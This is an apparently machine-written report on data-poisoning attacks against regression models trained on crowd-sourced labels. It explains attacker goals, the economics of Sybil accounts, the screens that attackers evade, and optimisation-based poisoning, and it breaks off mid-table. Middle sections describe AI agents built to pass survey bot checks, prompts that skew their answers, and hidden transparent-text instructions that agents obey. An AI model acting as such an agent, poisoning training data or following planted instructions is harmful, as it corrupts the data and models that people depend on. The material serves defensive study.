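# Poisoning attacks on regression models trained on crowd-sourced data

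## Regression, crowd-sourced data and poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the samples a computer program learns from. A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or a drug dose, and an attacker poisons its training data to make those predictions wrong. The attacker only needs a way to get samples into the training data, which an organisation provides when it pays strangers for samples. The attacker does not need access to the finished model or the machines that run it.

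The harm depends on what people do with the predictions. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that forecasts demand on an electricity grid. An attacker who pushes the forecast too low leaves the supplier short and may cause blackouts, while pushing it too high may overload the distribution system. Research on poisoning regression models is fairly new. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) present *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, and Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) still write in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that few researchers have looked at the problem.

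### The model and its errors

Each training sample has features, the numbers that describe a case (a house's floor area, its age, its number of rooms), and a label, the number to predict (its sale price). A linear model multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b

With a single feature this is a straight line of slope w and intercept b. The residual of a sample is its label minus the model's prediction, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals. Ordinary least squares picks the w and b that make the MSE on the training data as small as possible. Ridge regression, the version that most of the poisoning literature uses, adds a penalty on large weights:

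L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here n is the number of samples and λ sets the strength of the penalty; λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. The penalty keeps the model from fitting noise in the training data. Researchers usually measure an attack's damage by the rise in MSE on unpoisoned samples that were not used in training.

Because the residuals are squared, a residual of 2 adds as much to the loss as four residuals of 1. A line that misses many samples slightly can therefore have a lower loss than a line that fits nearly all of them and misses one badly. A sample whose features lie far from the average has high leverage, which means that changing its response value tilts the line more than the same change to a sample near the average.

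### Buying data from a crowd

A crowd-sourcing marketplace is a website where organisations post small paid tasks and strangers do them. The best-known was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Amazon's documentation uses the terms "requester" for the party that posts tasks and "worker" for the person who does them; this report uses "data buyer" and "contributor". Kauffman (2026), a former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the site once had more than 500,000 people signed up, doing work that ranged from surveys and data collection to content moderation. Amazon set its closure for 30 September 2026, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*, which lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer firms that recruit people for this work.

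Much of the data crowd workers produce is numerical, and some of it is used to train regression models, such as those that predict image quality. In *KonIQ-10k*, Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2018) gathered 1.2 million ratings of 10,073 photographs from 1,467 crowd workers, about 120 per photograph, to train a model to predict how good a picture looks. A later paper on the same dataset, *KonIQ-10k* (2019), reports that workers on the CrowdFlower marketplace scored technical quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

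The second case is the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people, recruited through Scale AI, rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then fitted a regression model to these ratings, in which a large language model supplies the features and a linear layer turns them into five scores per answer. They trained both parts together by minimising MSE.

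In both cases the data buyer chose the pictures or the answers, and the contributors supplied only labels. In other settings, contributors send the whole sample. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a form of personalised medicine, then still a prospect, in which patients' own devices would report measurements to a shared model. What contributors supply determines what a dishonest one can alter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter only labels, only features, or both.

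### One poisoned sample among ten

In a simple example, nine honest samples lie on the line y = x, at x = 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1. Least squares fits them exactly, with slope 1 and intercept 0. An attacker then adds one sample at x = 1 with the label 0, where an honest label would be 1.

The fit for a single feature needs only four sums over the ten samples:

- Σx = 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, so the average x is 0.55
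- Σy = 4.5 + 0 = 4.5, so the average y is 0.45
- Σx² = 3.1875 + 1 = 4.1875
- Σxy = 3.1875 + 0 = 3.1875

The slope is the co-variation of x and y divided by the variation of x:

slope = (3.1875 − 10 × 0.55 × 0.45) / (4.1875 − 10 × 0.55²) = 0.7125 / 1.1625 ≈ 0.61

intercept = 0.45 − 0.613 × 0.55 ≈ 0.11

The model now predicts 0.73 instead of 1 at x = 1, and 0.11 instead of 0 at x = 0. The original line still fits nine of the ten samples perfectly, but it misses the other by 1, so its sum of squared residuals is 1. The new line misses every sample, but least squares selects it because its sum is only 0.73.

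Leverage here is 1/10 plus the ratio of the squared distance from the average x to the variation of x. For a sample at x = 1, that is 0.1 + 0.45²/1.1625 ≈ 0.27, so the line at x = 1 moves by 0.27 for each unit by which the attacker moves the label. Because the poisoned sample pulls the line towards itself, it hides part of its own error, which shrinks from 1 to 0.73. The table compares this attack with two milder ones that each shift a label by 0.5.

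| Added sample | Slope | Intercept | MSE on the nine honest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | −0.05 | 0.003 |

The same false value harms the model about twice as much at the edge of the data as in the middle, where it lowers the whole line slightly and leaves the slope unchanged. Ridge regression does not prevent this. With λ = 0.01, the nine honest samples give a slope of 0.91, and adding the poisoned sample reduces it to 0.56, a fall nearly as large as without the penalty. The penalty discourages steep lines whether honest or poisoned samples make them steep.

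### Noise, carelessness and attacks on a finished model

The US standards agency NIST has published a common vocabulary for this field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes this from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the input it uses to make a prediction. A borrower who misstates her income to get a better rate from a trained model is attempting evasion. If she submits a batch of false loan records before the lender trains the model, she is poisoning it, and every later borrower may be affected.

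Collecting more data reduces the error caused by random noise, but not the error caused by poisoning if the fraction of poisoned samples stays the same. Suppose the nine honest labels each had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted slope would typically be off by about 0.1, in either direction. With 900 samples at the same nine positions, it would be off by about 0.01, because the errors mostly cancel. Poisoned samples all shift the slope in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel. If the attacker adds 100 copies of (1, 0) to 900 honest samples, the slope is 0.61, the same as with one copy and nine honest samples.

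Careless work, which falls between honest disagreement and deliberate attack, is common. In the first round of Wang and colleagues' collection, raters' agreement on helpfulness was 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable raters helped to raise it to 0.706, and by the end the team and its vendor had discarded about half of all the annotations. Some of the disagreement was honest, since people differ on what makes an answer helpful. Careless errors do not necessarily cancel out. Mint cites 2023 Swiss research that estimated that up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had AI models do their tasks, and contributors who paste from the same model may well share its mistakes. Unlike careless contributors, an attacker chooses errors for the harm they will do and places them where they will most influence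 the model.

### What attackers want, know and control

An indiscriminate attack raises the error on predictions in general. NIST calls this an availability attack because the model becomes useless to everyone. A targeted attack changes chosen predictions and leaves the rest intact. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes a targeted attack that happens before any model is trained, when a data buyer combines many workers' answers into one value per item. Malicious workers blend in with normal ones and distort the combined values only for items the attacker selected. Most of the regression literature, including work by Jagielski and colleagues, studies indiscriminate attacks.

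Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the training data, the learning algorithm and perhaps the trained weights. A black-box attacker has only similar data, or can only query the model and see its outputs. (NIST would classify the attacker with similar data as "gray-box".) Someone who signs up for tasks on a marketplace seldom sees what other contributors sent, so the white-box case overstates the ordinary threat. Researchers test against it anyway, because a defence that works only if the attacker lacks this knowledge is unreliable.

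The last quantity is how much of the data the attacker supplies. With n honest and p poisoned samples, the poisoning rate is ε = p/(n + p), the poisoned share of the whole training set. Some papers report the ratio r = p/n instead, which is always the larger number. The conversions are

ε = r/(1 + r)  and  r = ε/(1 − ε)

so 250 poisoned samples on top of 1,000 honest ones are r = 0.25 and ε = 20%. In the ten-sample example ε is 10% and r about 11%. Experiments rarely go beyond ε = 20%. Jagielski and colleagues justify the ceiling by the application: in crowd-sourcing, an attacker can reasonably control only a small fraction of the participants. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues disagree for data that come from sensors, where many devices share one manufacturer and one flaw, and an attacker who has broken into the first can take the others at almost no extra cost.

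### A label that can be a little wrong

Most work on poisoning concerns classification, where the label is one of a fixed set of classes. To corrupt the label on a photograph of a cat, an attacker has to call it something else, and anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the label is false. In regression the label is continuous. A house that sold for 400,000 can be entered at 410,000 or 600,000, and there is no exact point at which the price starts to look wrong. In the ten-sample example, lowering the label at x = 1 by s gives a slope of 1 − 0.39s, so even a small change to the label shifts the slope by a predictable amount. Jagielski and colleagues used this freedom to choose the label's value in their attack, which adjusts the features and the label together. The classification attacks they started from fixed the label at the outset and adjusted only the features.

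Crowd ratings come in whole steps, but small changes to them can still escape filtering. Wang and colleagues kept an answer in their dataset if its helpfulness ratings lay within two points of each other on the five-point scale, to allow for honest differences of opinion. A contributor who shifts every rating by one point can often stay within that tolerance. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) notes that an attack on regression may have a different aim from an attack on classification. One difference is that the attacker's success is a matter of degree, since a predicted price can be off by any amount while a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

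### The argument for a defence inside the learner

Weerasinghe and colleagues (2020) argue that regression algorithms trained on crowd-sourced data need a built-in defence. Organisations build datasets on marketplaces with the help of "individuals whose authenticity cannot be guaranteed", and these datasets are so large and complex that organisations may be unable to check all the samples and labels thoroughly. The algorithm must therefore be designed on the assumption that some of its training data are malicious. The defence they propose weights each sample by the geometry of its neighbourhood, and they say that it makes no assumptions about the attacker.

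A 2022 survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, supports the first premise. It traces the weakness of crowd-sensing, in which participants' devices send in measurements, to the lack of control over who participates. The market has changed a little since then. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, AI labs are turning to vendors that employ vetted experts. Vetting establishes who someone is and what they can do, but not whether they will act in good faith. The second premise depends on scale and money. Wang and colleagues' vendor had people review every annotation at least twice, for a dataset of some 21,000 answers.

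The conclusion is the weakest part because it does not follow from the two premises alone. They rule out trusting everyone and checking everything, but a data buyer could still check a few samples well or record which account sent each sample. Even if the learner needs a defence, that does not show that one can work there. A regression algorithm receives only features and labels, so it can discount poisoned samples only if those values distinguish them from honest ones. They do in the ten-sample example, where two samples at x = 1 have labels 1 and 0, and the other eight lie on a line that passes through the sample labelled 1. But an attacker who had supplied most of the samples could have placed them on a different line, and the same reasoning would then lead the algorithm to discard the honest ones.

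## How an attacker gets samples into a crowd-sourced dataset

A sample from a crowd-sourcing marketplace goes through five steps before a model trains on it. Someone opens an account, the account passes screening, its holder does a task, the data buyer pays for the work, and the answer enters the training set. The marketplace handles most of the first two steps, so the buyer may see little more about a contributor than an account number and a reputation score. The buyer then sees the answers and perhaps how fast the contributor typed them. If a false label was typed at normal speed from an account in good standing, the buyer sees nothing in these records that sets it apart from other labels.

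Most of the measured rates below come from online surveys rather than labelling work. Surveys recruit through the same kind of marketplace, so their rates are a rough guide to those in labelling work.

### Opening an account

An attacker can open new accounts or take over existing ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* lists bribery, hacked computers and stolen passwords as possible rather than documented ways to compromise honest workers. It treats adding new malicious workers as more realistic than tampering with data that honest workers have already sent.

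Accounts are much harder to open on some platforms than on others. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026), most research platforms do little to verify that a participant is human. Prolific, a marketplace that recruits people for surveys and AI training, does more. Denison's *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (2025) describes live identity checks when people join and further detection inside each study.

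An identity check stops one person from opening twenty accounts under invented names, but it does not establish who uses an account afterwards. The holder can sell it, rent it out or pass the tasks to someone cheaper, and the marketplace still has the same verified name on file. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, raises this objection to identity checks for surveys, since they cannot guarantee that a survey started by a human is also completed by one. For an attacker with money, the check mainly makes each account more expensive.

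Security researchers call many accounts run by one party Sybil accounts, after *The Sybil Attack* (2002) by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Douceur considered a network whose members know each other only through the messages they exchange, with no central authority to certify identities. In such a network, a member can test a newcomer only by setting a task that takes resources, such as solving a puzzle. The weakest honest newcomer has to be able to pass, so an attacker with ten times that newcomer's resources can pass as ten people. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of false identities. Vouching fails in a similar way, because if three accepted members can admit a newcomer, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as he likes.

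A marketplace can serve as the central authority that Douceur's network lacks, so his argument does not show that marketplaces must fail to stop Sybil attacks. But if a marketplace checks only e-mail addresses, an attacker needs just one new address for each Sybil account. Most of the other tests on a marketplace measure human skill or attention, and contributors take them at different times, so one patient person can pass them on many accounts.

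Where no authority screens contributors, suspect samples can arrive in large numbers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a case from September 2025 in which an open survey went from 32 responses to 2,334 in its fourth week, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. The warning signs it lists include similar IP addresses and e-mail addresses that follow one pattern, both of which a more careful attacker would vary.

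Crowd-sourced maps have the same weakness. For *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps, which estimates traffic from the movement of phones, showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. Every phone was genuine and reported its true position, so checking the phones one at a time would not have revealed that one man was pulling all of them.

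### What the usual screens catch

| Screen | What it catches | Who still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | One person opening many accounts under invented names | A verified person who lends, sells or misuses an account |
| Qualification test | People who lack the skill or the language | An attacker who has both |
| Attention check | Careless people and simple scripts | Anyone who reads the question, and many AI agents |
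| Test questions with known answers | Guesswork and frequent large errors | An attacker who errs rarely, slightly or only on other questions |
| Reputation score | Accounts with a record of rejected work | An account that did honest work until the attack |
| Typing and browser checks | Software that fills in the form | A person who types false answers |

Except for the identity check, every screen in the table tests for incompetence, inattention or automation, so a human attacker who does the task competently and attentively can pass the others.

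Attention checks are questions such as "select the third option to show that you are reading". *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025) cites earlier work showing that these checks have become less effective because so many studies use them, that software can answer them, and that they do not necessarily identify bots.

Test questions with known answers are harder to beat. Suppose an account answers 200 questions, including 20 test questions that the contributor cannot tell from the rest. To allow for honest mistakes, the data buyer rejects the account only if it gets more than two of the 20 wrong. An attacker who knows the right answers and falsifies ten of the 200 at random has a 93 per cent chance of passing. If he falsifies 40, his chance drops to 19 per cent.

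Where the buyer uses test questions, an attacker must either do a great deal of honest work or spread the attack over many more accounts and accept that the buyer will reject some of them. An attacker who falsifies only one answer in twenty, for example, needs accounts that supply 40 per cent of the dataset before the false answers make up 2 per cent of it.

An attacker can get around this check, however. If the buyer draws the test questions from a small pool, an attacker with several accounts will see the same ones repeatedly, and can answer those correctly while falsifying everything else. He can also keep his errors within the buyer's tolerance, as with the one-point shifts in ratings described earlier. And some tasks have no known answers to test with. For example, a buyer who collects blood-pressure readings from patients' own devices has no independent record of what each reading should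 have been.

An attacker can raise an account's reputation score by doing honest tasks, because the score is usually the share of the account's past work that buyers approved. The marketplace also pays him for those tasks. According to a letter replying to Westwood, published by ResearchDMR, critics overlook how difficult it is to build a reputation. Prolific and CloudResearch, another recruiter of survey participants, keep long-term profiles of each participant and compare devices and behaviour across surveys, so an AI agent that passes one check must still build a credible history. This is a fair objection to the claim that anyone can flood a well-run marketplace overnight, but it applies less to an attacker who is willing to wait, because he can do the honest tasks himself, on his own device, before he sends a false answer.

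### Answers written by AI

Until recently, an attacker with a hundred accounts needed human labour to answer on all of them. Westwood built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini to show that a language model could do this work instead. A prompt of about 500 words gave the agent a fictional age, income, education and home state for each survey and told it to answer as that person would. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention-check trials (20 different checks, 300 times each). Some checks try to expose an AI by asking for something few people can do, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7 per cent of these.

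Westwood's agent can also imitate mouse movements and type with plausible errors. To save time, though, he generated the main experimental answers directly from the language model, without simulating the mouse movements or typing. His results therefore show that the content of the answers passes inspection, but give much less evidence about whether the agent could hide its behaviour on the page.

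Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to participants from seven online platforms. Five of the tests separated humans from agents well. The best one flagged contributors who typed unusually fast or evenly, used too few keystrokes, or pasted text in ways people rarely do. Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working alone failed at least one, even with an extended version of Westwood's prompt.

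One agent, once finished, was never caught. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, but left out Google's reCAPTCHA test to avoid breaking the terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common, because nobody can earn money with them. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this less reassuring because the cost of running AI agents has been falling quickly. They add that operators of such agents can learn from each published set of tests which behaviour to suppress.

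Estimates of how common AI agents already are on crowd-sourcing platforms vary widely. On Zhang and colleagues' five tests, the failure rate was 6 per cent on Prolific, 14.3 per cent on the task marketplace Clickworker, 19.6 per cent on the Qualtrics survey panel and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 per cent from any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models.

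Prolific paid for Gordon and colleagues' study, employs two of its authors and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed and all 124 human-completed surveys in a trial, but Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the findings because Prolific has not released the tool. The two studies' results differ partly because Zhang and colleagues' tests can also flag a human who looks up an answer or pastes one in. Their 6 per cent rate for Prolific, based on 200 people, is not statistically distinguishable from the rate among people tested in person. Mechanical Turk was by far the worst in both studies, and has since closed as planned, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*.

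Gordon told Retraction Watch that the study had recruited participants with high approval ratings. If so, the flagged accounts on Mechanical Turk had good reputations. He also ran three chatbots through the survey, and they outperformed humans on nearly all of its quality measures. A data buyer who keeps only the most careful and consistent answers may therefore favour chatbots.

People who use AI for part of a task are more common and harder to count. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3 per cent of Prolific participants said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowd-work study in which up to 24 per cent of participants used a language model despite being asked not to. The same preprint reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45 per cent of submissions to its authors'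 own studies. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), reports more cautiously that 45 per cent of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, which would include anyone copying the question into a translation program.

Buyers can also wrongly suspect honest contributors. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) had suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots had entered one of its Prolific datasets. A critic then showed that the patterns could not establish this, and the researchers agreed.

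Nearly everyone who lets an AI do a paid task wants the money and does not care what the data buyer's model learns, so these rates do not measure poisoning. But an attacker can use the same software by adding one line to its prompt. Westwood's agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3 per cent of trials. After he added a sentence telling it never to give an answer that was negative towards China, the figure fell to 11.7 per cent. When told instead to favour one political party, the agent reversed its voting preference but still reported the same party affiliation for its fictional person, so a buyer who compared its background answers with those of honest contributors would have found nothing odd.

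He also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 people, so this was roughly 0.6 to 3 per cent of the sample. The margins were very thin, so the result is weak evidence of how far the same share would move a regression model, but it does show how few accounts a buyer of the data would have to notice.

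An attacker without an account may also be able to influence the labels if contributors rely on AI. Two of Zhang and colleagues' effective tests were instructions in transparent text, which people could not see but AI agents read and often obeyed. If an attacker could plant such text in the material to be labelled, such as a web page that the data buyer collects for rating, it might steer the labels of every contributor who gives the page to an AI. The survey experiment shows only that agents follow such instructions when the researcher plants them.

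### Payment and acceptance

An attacker most needs to tie a false account to something real, such as a bank account, when collecting payment. Twenty accounts paid through one bank account are easy to link to each other, but the marketplace holds the payment details and the data buyer usually does not. An attacker who cares little about the money can also leave it uncollected or let each account's real owner keep it.

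Much of the confidence in existing safeguards depends on the attacker wanting to be paid. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* points out that surveys pay little, and that a fraudster who is caught loses the earnings, the account and access to other platforms. Low pay and these penalties probably reduce fraud for profit, but they are little deterrent to the attackers that Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger imagine targeting a medical dataset in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), including a company that wants to damage a competitor and a speculator who has bet on a fall in a company's shares.

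The data buyer decides which samples enter the training set, and this is the last chance to reject one. The buyer can discard answers that are out of range, inconsistent or far from what others gave for the same item. All marketplace data contain some bad work, so buyers expect to throw some away. Sulik, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, puts the share of junk at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the platform. An attack that makes up 2 per cent of the data can go unnoticed among the ordinary bad work, and a buyer who does find a few false answers can easily mistake them for more of it.

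Price can push a buyer towards the weaker marketplaces, because the saving shows on the invoice but the buyer has to check the work to notice the loss. Bradley (2026), the chief executive of Prolific, writes in an open letter that the platforms with the lowest price per respondent were the most expensive once buyers discarded low-quality work. He puts the cost per good respondent at $74.43 on open marketplaces and $8.26 on platforms that recruit their own participants, though he has an obvious interest in the comparison.

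### How large a share one attacker can hold

Researchers who test attacks have to decide how much of the data the attacker controls. Jagielski and colleagues stop at 20 per cent because an attacker can control only a small number of participants, and because learning an accurate model above this rate becomes an ill-posed and perhaps impossible problem. The second reason is a reason to expect defences to fail at higher rates, but it does not show whether attackers can reach those rates.

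Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think an attacker could realistically poison a larger share of the dataset when many identical devices have the same flaw. They add that an attacker would want a larger share because each sample could then be less extreme, and so harder to detect, for about the same total damage.

Müller and colleagues start from a real dataset of patient records, pooled by a group of research centres called the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium. The group wanted others to be able to build models that predict the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The data came from 59 contributors, who supplied an average of 1.7 per cent each. When Müller and colleagues added 2 per cent poisoned samples, the median dosing error of the models they tried rose by about 29 per cent. One dishonest contributor of average size could have supplied close to that 2 per cent without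 any false accounts.

The 1.7 per cent is an average, so some of the 59 contributors must have supplied at least that much, and the largest may have supplied far more. But they belonged to a research consortium whose members could find out who the others were, and joining it would have been harder for a stranger than opening a marketplace account. An attacker in a large anonymous crowd would supply a much smaller share of the data than a member of a small, known group, but could more easily pose as several contributors.

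To supply a fraction ε of the samples in either of the two rating datasets described earlier, an attacker who adds accounts of average size needs ε/(1 − ε) times as many accounts as there are honest contributors.

| Dataset | Contributors | Average share of each | Accounts for ε = 2% | Accounts for ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dosing | 59 | 1.7% | 1.2 | 15 |
| HelpSteer2 (ratings of chatbot answers) | about 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 250 |
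| KonIQ-10k (ratings of photographs) | 1,467 | 0.07% | 30 | 367 |

One determined person with helpers or money could control twenty or thirty accounts. Running 250 verified accounts on one project without the marketplace linking any of them would take an organisation. Jagielski and colleagues' ceiling therefore looks sensible, even generous, for a marketplace that checks identities.

It does not hold for crowd-sourcing in general. The podiatry survey received about 2,300 responses in a few weeks through an open link, and if one party sent most of them, its share was far above 20 per cent. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' argument about identical devices applies to such cases if copies of one AI agent replace the sensors. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the threat from AI as much greater where participants can opt in than where researchers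 identify them beforehand.

### What a 2 per cent share costs

Zhang and colleagues' survey, which paid $1 and took a human 8.2 minutes, gives a basis for a rough price. Suppose a data buyer collects 10,000 honest samples at one sample per $1 task. To reach ε = 2 per cent, the attacker must add 10,000 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 204 samples. Westwood puts the cost of running his own agent at about $0.05 per survey.

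| How the attacker produces 204 samples | Running cost | Pay received | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 28 hours of work | $204 | $204 gained |
| Westwood's agent, if nothing detects it | $10 | $204 | $194 gained |
| The agent that evaded Zhang and colleagues' tests | $1,271 | $204 | $1,067 lost |

In two of the three cases, the data buyer pays the attacker for the poisoned samples. The third case deters anyone who does this for a living, but about $1,000 is a small sum for a company that wants to ruin a competitor's product. Supplying 20 per cent of the dataset takes 2,500 samples and would cost about $13,000 by the same method. Labelling tasks are often much shorter than a survey (rating a photograph takes seconds), so the real cost per sample may be far lower.

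These figures leave out the price of the accounts, which may well be the largest expense. An attacker needs only one account if it can do all 204 tasks. If the data buyer limits each account to ten tasks, the attacker needs 21 accounts for a 2 per cent share and 250 for a 20 per cent share, each with its own identity check and history. Westwood recommends that researchers ask marketplaces how many surveys they let one participant take per day or week, and a buyer can often set a limit for a single project as well. Such limits also slow honest contributors, and they restrain an attacker only as far as the marketplace can keep one person from holding many accounts.

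## How poisoned samples are made and how much damage they do

An attacker who controls some of the samples in a dataset still has to choose their values. In the ten-sample example, with one feature and one poisoned sample, it is easy to see where the sample will do most harm. But a real dataset may have hundreds of features, and an attacker with a hundred samples has to choose all their values together. Researchers therefore treat the choice as an optimisation problem.

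### The attacker's problem

The attacker cannot set the model's weights directly. He chooses samples, the data buyer trains on them together with the honest ones, and the damage depends on the weights that result. Jagielski and colleagues write this as two nested optimisations:

choose P to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here D is the honest training data, P the set of poisoned samples, θ the model's weights and constant, and L the training loss. W is the trained model's error on D′, a set of honest samples. The first line is the attacker's goal, and the second is the buyer's ordinary training. Any change to P changes the solution of the second line, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the model to find out how the change affects W.

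The attack is indiscriminate if D′ is a broad set of honest samples, and targeted if D′ contains only the cases the attacker cares about. A white-box attacker uses the real training data for D. An attacker without it solves the same problem with similar data and hopes that the poisoned samples work equally well on the real model.

The problem also needs a limit on the values a sample can take. Without one, a single poisoned sample can make the fitted line completely flat, as the label −1.58 at x = 1 does in the ten-sample example. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves more generally that, in a form of collaborative learning, an attacker can turn any attack on a linear regression model itself into one poisoned sample. Because buyers reject impossible values, researchers usually scale all features and labels to between 0 and 1 and keep the poisoned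 samples within that range.

### Which way to move a sample

An attacker who makes a hundred poisoned samples with 275 features each has to choose more than 27,000 numbers, too many to try every combination. He can instead start from a rough guess and improve it in small steps if he knows how changing a sample changes the trained weights.

The optimality conditions of the trained model supply this. When training ends, the loss is at its minimum, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero. If the attacker moves a sample z slightly, the gradient at the old weights is no longer zero, and retraining shifts the weights until it is. The shift follows from

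∂θ/∂z = −H⁻¹ · ∂g/∂z

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The term ∂g/∂z measures how much moving the sample disturbs the balance. H measures how firmly the whole dataset holds the weights in place, so the same disturbance moves a model with little data further. The attacker multiplies the result by the rate at which W changes with the weights. This tells him which small move of the sample will do the most damage, without retraining for every candidate.

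With the features fixed, an attacker does the most damage to a least-squares or ridge model by setting each poisoned label to an end of its allowed range, because the model's MSE on honest samples is a convex function of the poisoned labels and a convex function reaches its maximum at an extreme. Moving a label changes the MSE roughly in proportion to the gap, at that sample's features, between the predictions of the poisoned and clean models. In the ten-sample example, the poisoned line predicts 0.73 at x = 1 and the clean line predicts 1, so lowering the label further raises the MSE, and each step raises it more than the last as the gap widens.

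Moving a poisoned sample's features can increase the damage in two ways. Features further from the average give the sample more leverage, and a larger gap between its label and the honest line makes it pull harder on the fitted line. The table shows both effects for an attacker who starts by copying the honest sample (0.75, 0.75) from the ten-sample example.

| Step | Poisoned sample | MSE on the nine honest samples |
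|---|---|---|
| Replace the label y with 1 − y | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.004 |
| Lower the label to its limit | (0.75, 0) | 0.008 |
| Move the feature to its limit | (1, 0) | 0.022 |

The last two steps multiply the damage by about six, and the sample ends at (1, 0), a corner of the allowed square. A sample at the opposite corner, (0, 1), would do the same harm. The honest line passes through the other two corners, so a sample at either of them would do no harm.

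With many features, the most damaging sample is not guaranteed to lie exactly in a corner, though Jagielski and colleagues observed that the most effective ones lie near corners. A step-by-step search can also stop at a position that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the damage it achieves is a lower limit on the damage an ideal attacker could do. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) instead looks for the overall optimum for a related classification model. It uses the same optimality conditions to merge the two nested problems into one that a general-purpose solver can search.

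### The optimisation attack

Jagielski and colleagues' optimisation attack applies this procedure to linear models. The attacker copies random honest samples and changes their labels. He then takes each sample in turn, moves it in the direction that raises the error most, pulls it back if it leaves the allowed range, and retrains the model. He keeps cycling through the samples until the error stops rising. More elaborate ways of choosing the starting samples did little better than choosing them at random.

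The attacker needs to know the features, the learning algorithm and either the training data or a similar dataset. The attacker must also choose how to set the starting labels, whether to move only the features or the label as well, and which honest samples to use for measuring the error. The table gives the resulting MSE at a 20 per cent poisoning rate for LASSO, a linear model that penalizes the absolute size of its weights and so sets many of them to zero.

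| Starting label | What moves | Error measured on | Loan data | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | features | training data | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | features | training data | 0.033 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and label | training data | 0.029 | 0.052 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | features and label | training data | 0.032 | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and label | separate honest data | – | 0.369 |
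| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | features and label | separate honest data | 0.038 | – |

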